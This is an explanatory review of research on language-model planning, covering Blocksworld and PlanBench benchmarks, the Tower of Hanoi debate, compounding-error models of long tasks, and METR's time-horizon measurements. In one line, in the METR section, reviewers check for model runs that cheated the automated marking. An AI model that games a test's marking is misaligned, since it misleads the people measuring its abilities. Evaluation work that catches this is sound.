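A model that can plan should presumably also answer simpler questions about actions. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,040 questions on eight component skills of planning, across 13 domains. Most of the 15 models tested did badly, including reasoning models. The paper appeared in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, but the models are mostly from 2024 and 2025.

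The table shows each skill with a correct answer from the three-block example above, in which C starts on A and B stands alone. Scores are percentages. GPT-4o was the strongest overall of the models without reasoning training.

| Skill | Correct answer in the example | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Best of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every action that is possible now | Lift C off A; pick up B | 25 | 44 | 44 |
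| State everything that an action changes | Lifting C off A clears A and fills the hand, and C is no longer clear or on A | 78 | 89 | 89 |
| Name a fact that can never become true | A is on top of A | 32 | 66 | 68 |
| Name an action that can never become possible | Stack A on A | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Find the first impossible step in a plan | In "lift C off A, pick up B", the second, because the hand is full | 62 | 26 | 78 |
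| Remove needless steps from a plan | Cut "pick up B, put B down" | 54 | 46 | 65 |
| Name a fact that every plan must bring about | A has nothing on top of it | 29 | 56 | 56 |
| Choose a step that brings the goal closer | Lift C off A | 55 | 80 | 80 |

Kokel and colleagues conclude that even frontier models are still far from reasoning reliably about planning. The weakest results seem to support this conclusion. The best model listed the possible actions successfully less than half the time, and a system that can't list them has no obvious way to search through them.

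Some of the low scores have less to do with planning, though. A list of possible actions counted as correct only if it was complete and contained nothing extra. With partial credit for incomplete lists, o1-preview's score rises from 44 to 57 per cent. On the question about the first impossible step, o1-preview scored 26 per cent, but 86 per cent of its wrong answers were off by one, so it may have miscounted.

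The limit on answer length is a bigger problem. Kokel and colleagues allowed most models 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which is very little for a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1, the only model that Corrêa and colleagues also tested, gave the correct list of possible actions only 5 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V3, a model from the same company without the long chain of thought, managed 21 per cent. But Corrêa and colleagues set no limit of their own, and DeepSeek-R1, though perhaps a later version, solved 157 of their 360 large tasks. A model that can write those plans can presumably tell which actions are possible, so DeepSeek-R1 probably often ran out of tokens before it reached an answer.

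Kokel and colleagues gave OpenAI's two open reasoning models, GPT OSS 20B and 120B, a longer limit of 4,000 tokens because of their longer chains of thought, but still saw no general improvement. The larger model chose a step towards the goal 78 per cent of the time but never produced a complete list of possible actions. The format of its answers could explain this difference as easily as ignorance of the rules could. Testing this would require giving the same questions to the models that did well on the large tasks, with as many tokens as they need to work through them.

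### Room for working

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tried to separate the effect of a task's structure from that of its wording. They tested Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5-72B on 40 Blocksworld tasks, renaming a growing share of the predicates and actions. The shortest plan for each task stayed the same, so only the wording could account for a change in the score.

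The model solved 67.5 per cent of the tasks with the original names, 62.5 per cent with a quarter of the names changed, 47.5 per cent with half changed, 37.5 per cent with three quarters changed and 40 per cent with all of them changed. It never refused a task, but it wrote more malformed or impossible actions when names were changed.

This fits the older finding that models rely on words, but the evidence is weak. With only 40 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 52 to 80 per cent for the original names and from 26 to 55 per cent for the fully renamed version. The same paper also reports a result in the opposite direction, with the model solving 30 per cent of a sample of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35 per cent of a sample from Mystery Blocksworld. That comparison is less reliable than the main experiment because the two samples contained different tasks. Debnath and colleagues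 say they can't explain the result.

They also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. An action such as "stack b12 b7" takes perhaps eight tokens, so the limit would allow a plan of about 250 steps if the model showed no working. That rules out the longest plans in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, whatever the model's ability. The plans for these 40 tasks fit easily, because none needs more than ten steps. The model would also have room to write down the position of the blocks after each step and check one plan from beginning to end.

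Within the token limit, the model couldn't try many plans, notice where each went wrong and start again. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used 65,536 tokens on a single obfuscated task, 32 times the limit. It also wrote more on obfuscated tasks than on ordinary ones, so a fixed limit could widen the gap between the two. The experiment therefore shows how renaming affects a model that answers briefly. Debnath and colleagues tested no frontier models and make no claim about them.

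A strange result from Oxford may have a similar cause. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on four PlanBench tests, with each model working alone and as part of a system in which it translates the task into PDDL and a classical planner finds the plan. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The last row is a version of the delivery domain with its names disguised.

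| PlanBench test | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Obfuscated deceptive logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

On these figures, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.4, fails most of the tasks that another company's small, fast model almost always solves. It also does much worse than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which averaged 76.6 per cent alone.

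The gap between the two models is between 47 and 90 points, which is too wide for the marking method to explain. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference answer, which is less reliable than using a validator and might reject a valid plan that takes a different route. But when they marked the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, the success rate on these tests varied by up to 10 points.

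A more likely explanation is that La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with its long chain of thought switched off. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.4*, the model's reasoning effort is "none" unless the developer asks for more, and they may have kept this default. This would fit the rest of the table, because the same model could translate the tasks well enough for a planner to solve nearly all of them. It evidently understood the tasks but mostly failed to find the plans. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but anyone could check it by rerunning the test with reasoning switched on.

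Until someone does, the GPT-5.4 figures are poor evidence that frontier models still can't plan. They do show why such claims need careful reading, since readers can infer little from a model's name alone about how much work it did before answering.

### What classical planners still do better

If a classical planner's code is correct, every plan it returns is valid, and many classical planners will eventually find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. A language model guarantees neither. Corrêa and colleagues used a validator to count only the valid plans, but someone who uses a model without one won't know which plans to trust. Unsolvable tasks are a particular risk. When Kambhampati's group gave o1 Blocksworld tasks that had no solution, the model identified only 27 per cent of them as unsolvable and wrote a plan for about half.

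Planners also remain clearly better than language models at finding the shortest plan. To be sure that a six-step plan is the shortest, a solver has to rule out every plan of five steps or fewer. Optimal planners do this systematically, but a language model that writes down a good plan has no comparable way to show that a shorter one doesn't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, tends to put every block on the table first, which often wastes moves because some blocks were already in the right place.

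The planners need far less hardware than the language models. Corrêa and colleagues ran each planner on a single processor core, where it typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. A warehouse that solves thousands of similar tasks a day and already has a PDDL description would have little reason to pay for a language model to do the planning.

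Most people don't have a PDDL description, though, and language models have the advantage that they can start from ordinary language. In the system that La Malfa and colleagues built, the model writes the description and a planner solves it. If the planner or a validator reports a problem, the model revises the description, up to four times. The system raised GPT-5-mini's average on the PlanBench tests from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent.

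But if the model leaves out a rule, the planner will return a valid plan for the wrong problem. Translation can also reduce the number of problems solved by a model that already plans well. On the longest puzzles from SokoBench, a set of simplified Sokoban tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78 per cent alone and 20 per cent with the planner.

### A test that could settle the dispute

These results refute the strongest form of the old claim, that language models can't plan. They are still consistent with Kambhampati's newer claim, that reasoning models retrieve approximate plans, because every domain in these studies was public before the companies trained their models.

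A decisive test would need unpublished domains. A researcher could invent a dozen after a model's training has ended, with new rules as well as new names. In one, lifting a block might lock its neighbours until the hand has moved something else. Each new domain would need to be compared with a familiar one of about the same difficulty, so that harder rules couldn't explain a low score.

Debnath and colleagues offer a way to match tasks by the length of their shortest plan. They tested a shortcut used in planners, which is to assume that facts never become false, and found that it ranks tasks by this length very well, with an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. They tested it only on tasks of up to 12 steps, so a researcher would have to confirm that it works for longer ones. The models would also need several attempts at each task and as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro used, and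 a validator should check the plans.

If a model did about as well in the new domains as in the familiar ones, approximate retrieval would explain very little, since there would be no similar plans to retrieve. If its score fell sharply while the planners' scores held steady, Kambhampati would have strong evidence that training had mostly given it a large stock of partial solutions. A moderate drop would be harder to interpret, because people also do better at the kinds of puzzles they have practised. Researchers could then help settle the question by testing whether the model improves after a few dozen tasks in a new domain, as a person would, or needs thousands.

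## Why accuracy falls as the number of steps grows

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 have written valid plans of several hundred steps, yet language models in other recent studies fail on puzzles that take only twenty or thirty moves. Researchers often explain such failures with a short calculation of how small errors add up. The calculation is correct, but its assumptions fit some models much better than others.

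### The compounding-error argument

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*. Suppose also that errors at different steps are independent and that a single error ruins the result. The model then gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps with probability

*P*(*n*) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

At *p* = 0.99, the model completes 25 steps 78 per cent of the time and 100 steps only 37 per cent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model completes with a given success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a success rate of one half, that gives 69 steps at *p* = 0.99 and 693 at *p* = 0.999. An improvement that would barely show on a one-step test therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

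Sinha and colleagues credit similar assumptions to a 2023 talk by LeCun, which included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes each token on the basis of the tokens before it.) The assumption that matters most is that the model never repairs a mistake. If it catches and fixes a share *r* of its errors, an error survives a given step with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and the formula becomes

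*P*(*n*) = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table compares a model that never recovers from its errors with one that catches 90 per cent of them. Both get 99 per cent of steps right at the first attempt.

| Steps | Success without recovery | Success with 90 per cent of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 8% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A model's accuracy per step is a poor guide to how many steps it can complete unless we also know how often it recovers from mistakes. It cannot recover from some mistakes, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner. The error rate may also change during a task, for example because one mistake makes the next more likely.

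### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known experiment on this subject is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus called a knockout blow. It used four puzzles whose length the researchers could control. The Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 and eight need 255. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces in a row must change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was block stacking.

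Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes. On the largest puzzles, both kinds solved almost nothing. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same size.

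The error rate per move seems to rise with the size of the puzzle, since a constant rate can't explain such a sharp fall in accuracy. Marcus reads Apple's chart as showing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle with seven discs less than 80 per cent of the time and almost never solved it with eight. If the error rate were constant, a model that solved seven discs 70 per cent of the time should still solve eight about 49 per cent of the time. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs before its first error, but fewer than 50 with twelve.

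Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, made three main objections:

- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. Apple had tested such cases and counted every one as a failure.
- A list of moves uses about ten tokens per move, so 64,000 tokens hold the solution for only 12 or 13 discs. Some models stopped early and wrote that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long.
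- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models usually wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials.

The River Crossing objection is right, and Apple's revised version leaves out those cases along with all Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 discs. The token limit explains much less of the collapse. Lawsen's corrected version notes that most models collapsed before nine discs, well within the limit, and suggests that they ended their answers early. But a model that merely stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list. Shojaee and colleagues instead report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight discs.

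They also tested whether chance caused the failures. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long answer has many chances for an unlucky choice. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, it failed at eight discs. With the usual randomness, it solved 18 per cent of the eight-disc puzzles and failed at nine.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which retested two of the puzzles, also criticises the use of unsolvable cases. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a Tower of Hanoi test with ten discs labelled in random order, so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong. The prompt explained how to choose the disc for each move by writing the move number in binary and finding the position of the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is third from the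 right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of required moves grew.

Lawsen's programs are compatible with the wrong moves Apple observed, because a model can write down a method that works for any number of discs and still make mistakes when carrying it out step by step. The program is weak evidence of reasoning, though, because the model may have memorised it.

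### Carrying out a given plan

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the experimenter names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the total after those two words is 25.

Open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families first answered directly, without written working. Most got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the formula with a constant *p* overestimates their accuracy.

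Accuracy may fall because the text gets longer or because the models' earlier mistakes lead to new ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a made-up history in which they controlled the share of errors. When the history had no errors, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and found that larger models were no less prone to it. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a long run of wrong sums makes another wrong sum a likely continuation.

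The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used a chain of thought, and they did equally well at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Training that rewards correct answers may have weakened the models' tendency to continue the pattern of earlier answers. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may work out each sum independently.

The test then asked for many additions in a single answer. The figures below are the largest number of additions that each model completed with at least 80 per cent accuracy.

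| Model | Additions in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without a chain of thought, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six steps. To reach 2,176 steps without ever repairing an error, GPT-5 would need an accuracy of about 99.99 per cent per addition. But a model can add numbers in any order and in groups, so each step doesn't have to depend on the one before. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

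### One move at a time

If a model's own history causes errors, a harness can remove that history. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to the model handles one move. The system discards answers that show signs of being unreliable and keeps asking until one move leads every other by a fixed number of votes.

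Voting of this kind is very powerful when errors are rare and independent. If a model is right with probability *p*, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong move, a required lead of *k* votes produces the wrong move with probability

1 / (1 + [*p* / (1 − *p*)]<sup>*k*</sup>).

For *p* = 0.99 and a lead of four, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a hundred million, so a task of a million moves would succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The system can therefore recover from errors, which the simple formula does not account for.

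Voting fails on moves that a model usually gets wrong. By the same formula, if a model gets a particular move right only 40 per cent of the time, a lead of three votes selects the correct move just 23 per cent of the time, and a larger lead lowers that figure further. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such moves in Checker Jumping when they gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move per call. Most moves were almost free of errors, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time in puzzles with 12 or more pieces of each colour. In the Tower of Hanoi, its error rate stayed at or below 8 per cent at every step in puzzles with up to 12 discs, which explains why voting works well there.

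In their remedy, when the model's votes on a move disagree, the harness prompts it for the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before. A wrong move may then lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which the model can correct. The model needs some history to notice its errors, though too much lets them spread. On the 195-move puzzle with 13 pieces of each colour, o4-mini never succeeded with single moves and voting, but it succeeded 76 per cent of the time with this lookahead.

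### A corridor with one box

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The player only has to walk towards the goal, so the correct plan for a horizontal corridor is the same letter repeated, such as R, R, R, R. Almost the only choice the player can get wrong is when to stop.

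The corridors were between 5 and 100 squares long, in steps of 5, and each appeared in four orientations. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B tried each one eight times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. All three got worse once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and they almost always failed on the longest corridors. Many failures came from miscounting the squares. On long corridors the models often repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens. GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at length 50, which Monti and colleagues tentatively attributed to memorisation.

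They also gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner and a correct PDDL description of the rules, so the model had to describe just the particular corridor. This helped modestly. The descriptions contained syntax errors in only 7 of 320 attempts, but many gave the wrong corridor length, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle from the one posed.

In the preprint, Monti and colleagues take these results as evidence of "inherent architectural limitations" and a fundamental constraint on planning ahead. They drop both claims in the published abstract, where they attribute the decline to errors that accumulate without recovery and say that longer reasoning alone might not overcome problems with counting characters and with long but simple state tracking. The softer wording fits the experiment much better, because a model that can't count a row of identical symbols will fail this task however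 well it plans, and the experiment didn't vary the architecture in a controlled way. Gemini 2.5 Flash also solved most of the longest corridors in the Oxford study, so the drop after 25 moves is not a general limit on language models.

### The Deterministic Horizon

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes the most detailed case for an architectural limit. In its main puzzle, the model must put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. For example, turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 takes two swaps. The simple routine of repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always works, so the difficulty is mostly in remembering the current arrangement.

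Guo and colleagues define a model's horizon as the number of necessary swaps at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. The horizons of twelve models ranged from 19 to 31 swaps. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17 to 42 per cent by written reasoning and 76 to 94 per cent when they could use an exact search program. The program finds the answer itself, so the remaining errors came from giving it the puzzle and copying out the result.

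GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of the puzzles at a depth of ten swaps and 34 per cent at thirty. With a constant error rate, the second figure would have been about 47 per cent. Guo and colleagues therefore let the error rate grow with the step number *d*. For GPT-4o they put it at 0.02 + 0.001*d*, which means about 2 per cent at the start and 5 per cent by step 30. The chance of an error-free sequence is then at most roughly

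exp(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*<sup>2</sup>),

which drops to one half at about 22 steps. For a success rate of 95 per cent, the same formula allows only two or three steps. The curve matches GPT-4o's results well, but it should, since they chose its parameters to fit those results.

One proposed explanation for the drop in accuracy involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Before writing each token, the model assigns weights to the earlier tokens and uses those weights to combine information from them. On this account, the weights spread over more tokens as the chain of thought gets longer. The few tokens that record the current state of the problem then contribute a weaker signal, and the model is more likely to misread that state.

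Guo and colleagues argue that as the text grows, less of attention's capacity to carry information is usable at each step. Using rough guesses about GPT-4o's size, and assuming that the information stored at different tokens overlaps little, they calculated a total capacity of more than 18,000 bits. An arrangement of 16 items takes only about 44 bits, so total capacity is clearly not the problem. Their argument treats the model as rereading the whole arrangement through attention at every step, although a network can also pass information along by other routes.

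The paper acknowledges that it has no proof connecting the capacity calculation to the rising error rate. It measures how attention spreads in several open models, but the spread accounts for only about 11 per cent of the growth in errors that its formula requires. It attributes the rest to weakening attention on the most important tokens, which it doesn't measure separately.

Their other main argument is that training didn't help. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions, each the shortest possible, and its accuracy on the deeper puzzles rose by only 0.9 percentage points. But this was a small model learning to imitate examples. The reward-based training that developers use for reasoning models could teach a model to check and repair its own record.

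A model's horizon seems to depend partly on its training. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 31 swaps, slightly more than o3, a larger model from the same company. Guo and colleagues attribute this to how o3-mini reasons rather than to its architecture. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort and treat the resulting horizons as lower bounds.

### The 8-puzzle

A low score on a short puzzle can also reflect difficulty in finding the plan. The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. The shortest solution never takes more than 31 moves. The player can't simply fix one tile at a time, as they can in the swapping puzzle, because moving one tile into place often pushes another out.

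Schepanowski and Ling tested four models on 50 of these puzzles in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (November 2025). GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 per cent when the prompt included worked examples of a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle under any prompt. Most failures began with an illegal move, which suggests that the models lost track of the puzzle's state. Success didn't fall steadily as the shortest solution got longer.

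GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68 per cent when it could resume from its last valid position, with up to three more attempts, and was given a description of its error and the length of the shortest solution. The compounding formula does not account for this kind of recovery, though the model relied on an outside program to do the checking.

Schepanowski and Ling then tried to remove state tracking from the task. At every step they gave the model the current board and a list of legal moves, asked for one move and updated the board themselves. No model solved any puzzle, and most runs ended because the model returned to an earlier position. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to track the board.

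That conclusion goes too far, because each call showed the model only its previous move. The model could neither tell which earlier positions to avoid nor continue a plan from the last call. One-move calls work for the Tower of Hanoi because a fixed rule determines the next move from the current position. A person who forgot everything after each move of an 8-puzzle might also keep returning to the same positions.

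### How some plans reach hundreds of steps

The table sets these ceilings beside the competition-sized planning tasks of Corrêa and colleagues.

| Test | Models include | Limit on working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini | 64,000 tokens | Almost no success from eight or nine discs |
| Corridors, Monti and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini | 32,768 tokens | Decline beyond about 25 moves |
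| Swapping neighbours, Guo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, o3 | Medium effort for reasoning models | 50 per cent success at 19 to 31 swaps |
| 8-puzzle, Schepanowski and Ling | GPT-5-Thinking | 64,000 tokens | 30 per cent solved at best |
| Competition tasks, Corrêa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 | None set by the researchers | Valid plans of over 200 steps, the longest 1,729 |

The results differ partly because they measure different things. The plan of 1,729 steps is the longest that succeeded, whereas a horizon is the length at which half the attempts fail. This can't be the whole explanation, because at a constant error rate of 2 per cent per step and with no recovery, the chance of completing 1,729 steps is less than one in a trillion.

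Newer models and higher token limits probably explain some of the gap. On some tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used twice as many tokens as the corridor test allowed. But these two differences can't explain all of it. GPT-5 wrote the longest plan, yet a version of the same model failed on most 8-puzzles, even though it had 64,000 tokens to find a few dozen moves.

The kind of plan seems to matter more than its length. In the 1,729-step plan, a lift can serve its passengers one by one, so the model has little to track at any point and can ignore passengers who have arrived. In the swapping puzzle and the 8-puzzle, an early mistake changes the arrangement that every later move depends on.

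A repetitive plan can still be hard. Lift passengers have names that the model can tick off a list, but the squares of a corridor all look the same, so the model has to keep count. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Better measures would be how much information the model must carry from one step to the next and whether it can check that information against something already written down.

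### Architecture or training

Kambhampati told Marcus that he thinks of reasoning models as "learning to approximate the unfolding of an algorithm over increasing inference lengths." On this view, training can keep raising the number of steps a model can handle before it fails, without ever giving it a method that works however many steps a problem has. By contrast, more training would barely move a strict architectural limit.

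The swapping puzzle is a good way to tell these apart. Researchers could take a large open model, give it enough tokens to check its work, and reward it for correct solutions to puzzles of up to 30 swaps. They could then test it on puzzles that need 60 or 100 swaps. If the horizon stayed near 30, Guo and colleagues would have much better evidence than their experiment with Llama provides. If it rose to 60 but the model failed soon afterwards, the result would fit Kambhampati's description. If the model kept solving puzzles well beyond its training range, that would be evidence against both.

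The opposite experiment would keep the training fixed and change the architecture. Guo and colleagues suggest testing state-space models, which carry a running summary forward instead of looking back over all the earlier text. Sinha and colleagues found a hint that architecture could matter. Qwen3-Next, which combines standard attention with another mechanism, did better on their addition task than larger models that use only standard attention. But the researchers didn't control for differences in the models' training, and they describe their findings as observations about current models rather than inherent properties of the design.

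An easier test would interrupt a model every ten swaps, delete its working and restart it with only the current arrangement. If spreading attention causes the errors, the error rate should return to its starting level after each restart. Pushkin and Abbé's experiments suggest the results would be mixed. Giving models one move at a time usually helped, which fits the attention argument. But o4-mini failed on the hardest Checker Jumping moves even with a short prompt and no history, and other models had trouble with largely different moves. Differences in training could explain those errors, but a limit that grows with the length of the text can't.

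## From self-contained test tasks to real long projects

Unlike a puzzle, real work such as finding a fault in a payment system has no definite number of steps, so researchers measure its length by how long it takes a person. On the best-known such measure, the tasks language models can do have grown from about four minutes in 2023 to about a working week in late 2026. But internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that models are reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. Much of that gap may come from how the two sources count time.

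### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. METR finds it in four steps:

1. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of a few very slow people. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
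2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and a harness. Programs mark the results, and reviewers look for runs that cheated the marking.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is found in the same way.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from near-certain success to near-certain failure. If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

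*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>).

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and a model that succeeds usually finishes much sooner. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

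In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects using human time to rank them. He gives the example of a task in which the model must write code that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any twice. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

### Why the 80 per cent horizon is so short

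If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of every task, the compounding-error formula would apply, with minutes in place of steps. The 80 per cent horizon would be about 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, so under this assumption its 80 per cent horizon would be about an hour and a half. METR's figure was 27 minutes, or about 0.09 times the 50 per cent horizon.

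Claude failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than the constant-rate model predicts. Differences in failure rate between tasks would produce this pattern. Suppose that on three tasks in ten Claude has an even chance of failing in any 20 minutes of work, while on the other seven it has an even chance of failing in any ten hours. It would then succeed on 80 per cent of 27-minute tasks and half of those that take 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR's curve implies. Other mixtures would also fit, as would a tendency to make most mistakes early, for example by misreading the instructions.

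METR's results for GPT-5 are more direct evidence that difficulty varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, all six attempts would have succeeded on only about one task in 64. Something other than length must make some tasks much harder for the model. Running the model again won't help users with a task that it always fails.

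The ratio of 0.09 is imprecise. METR (2026) notes that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a model improves on very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the model's 80 per cent horizon can fall even though it hasn't become worse at any task. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude's 50 per cent horizon was also wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

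### From four minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from that release. A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to a fifth, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

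| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
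| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version, added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 h | |

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR can't place the upper end of a model's curve without tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Lee quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 as "extremely noisy."

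The speed of the trend also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the old collection of tasks and 89 days on the new one. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and cut one GPT-4 version's horizon by more than half, which makes the line between them steeper.

METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the headline result, relaying a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That figure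 is second-hand and comes from a different set of tasks, so we can't treat it as the next row of the table.

### Newcomers' times and tidy tasks

METR's timings come from people who are new to the project. They get the same instructions as the model and have never seen the code, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already works on the project would often be much faster. When METR tested models on issues from its own software, the engineers who maintained that software solved them 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractors. Twelve hours of a newcomer's time could therefore correspond to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of a maintainer's.

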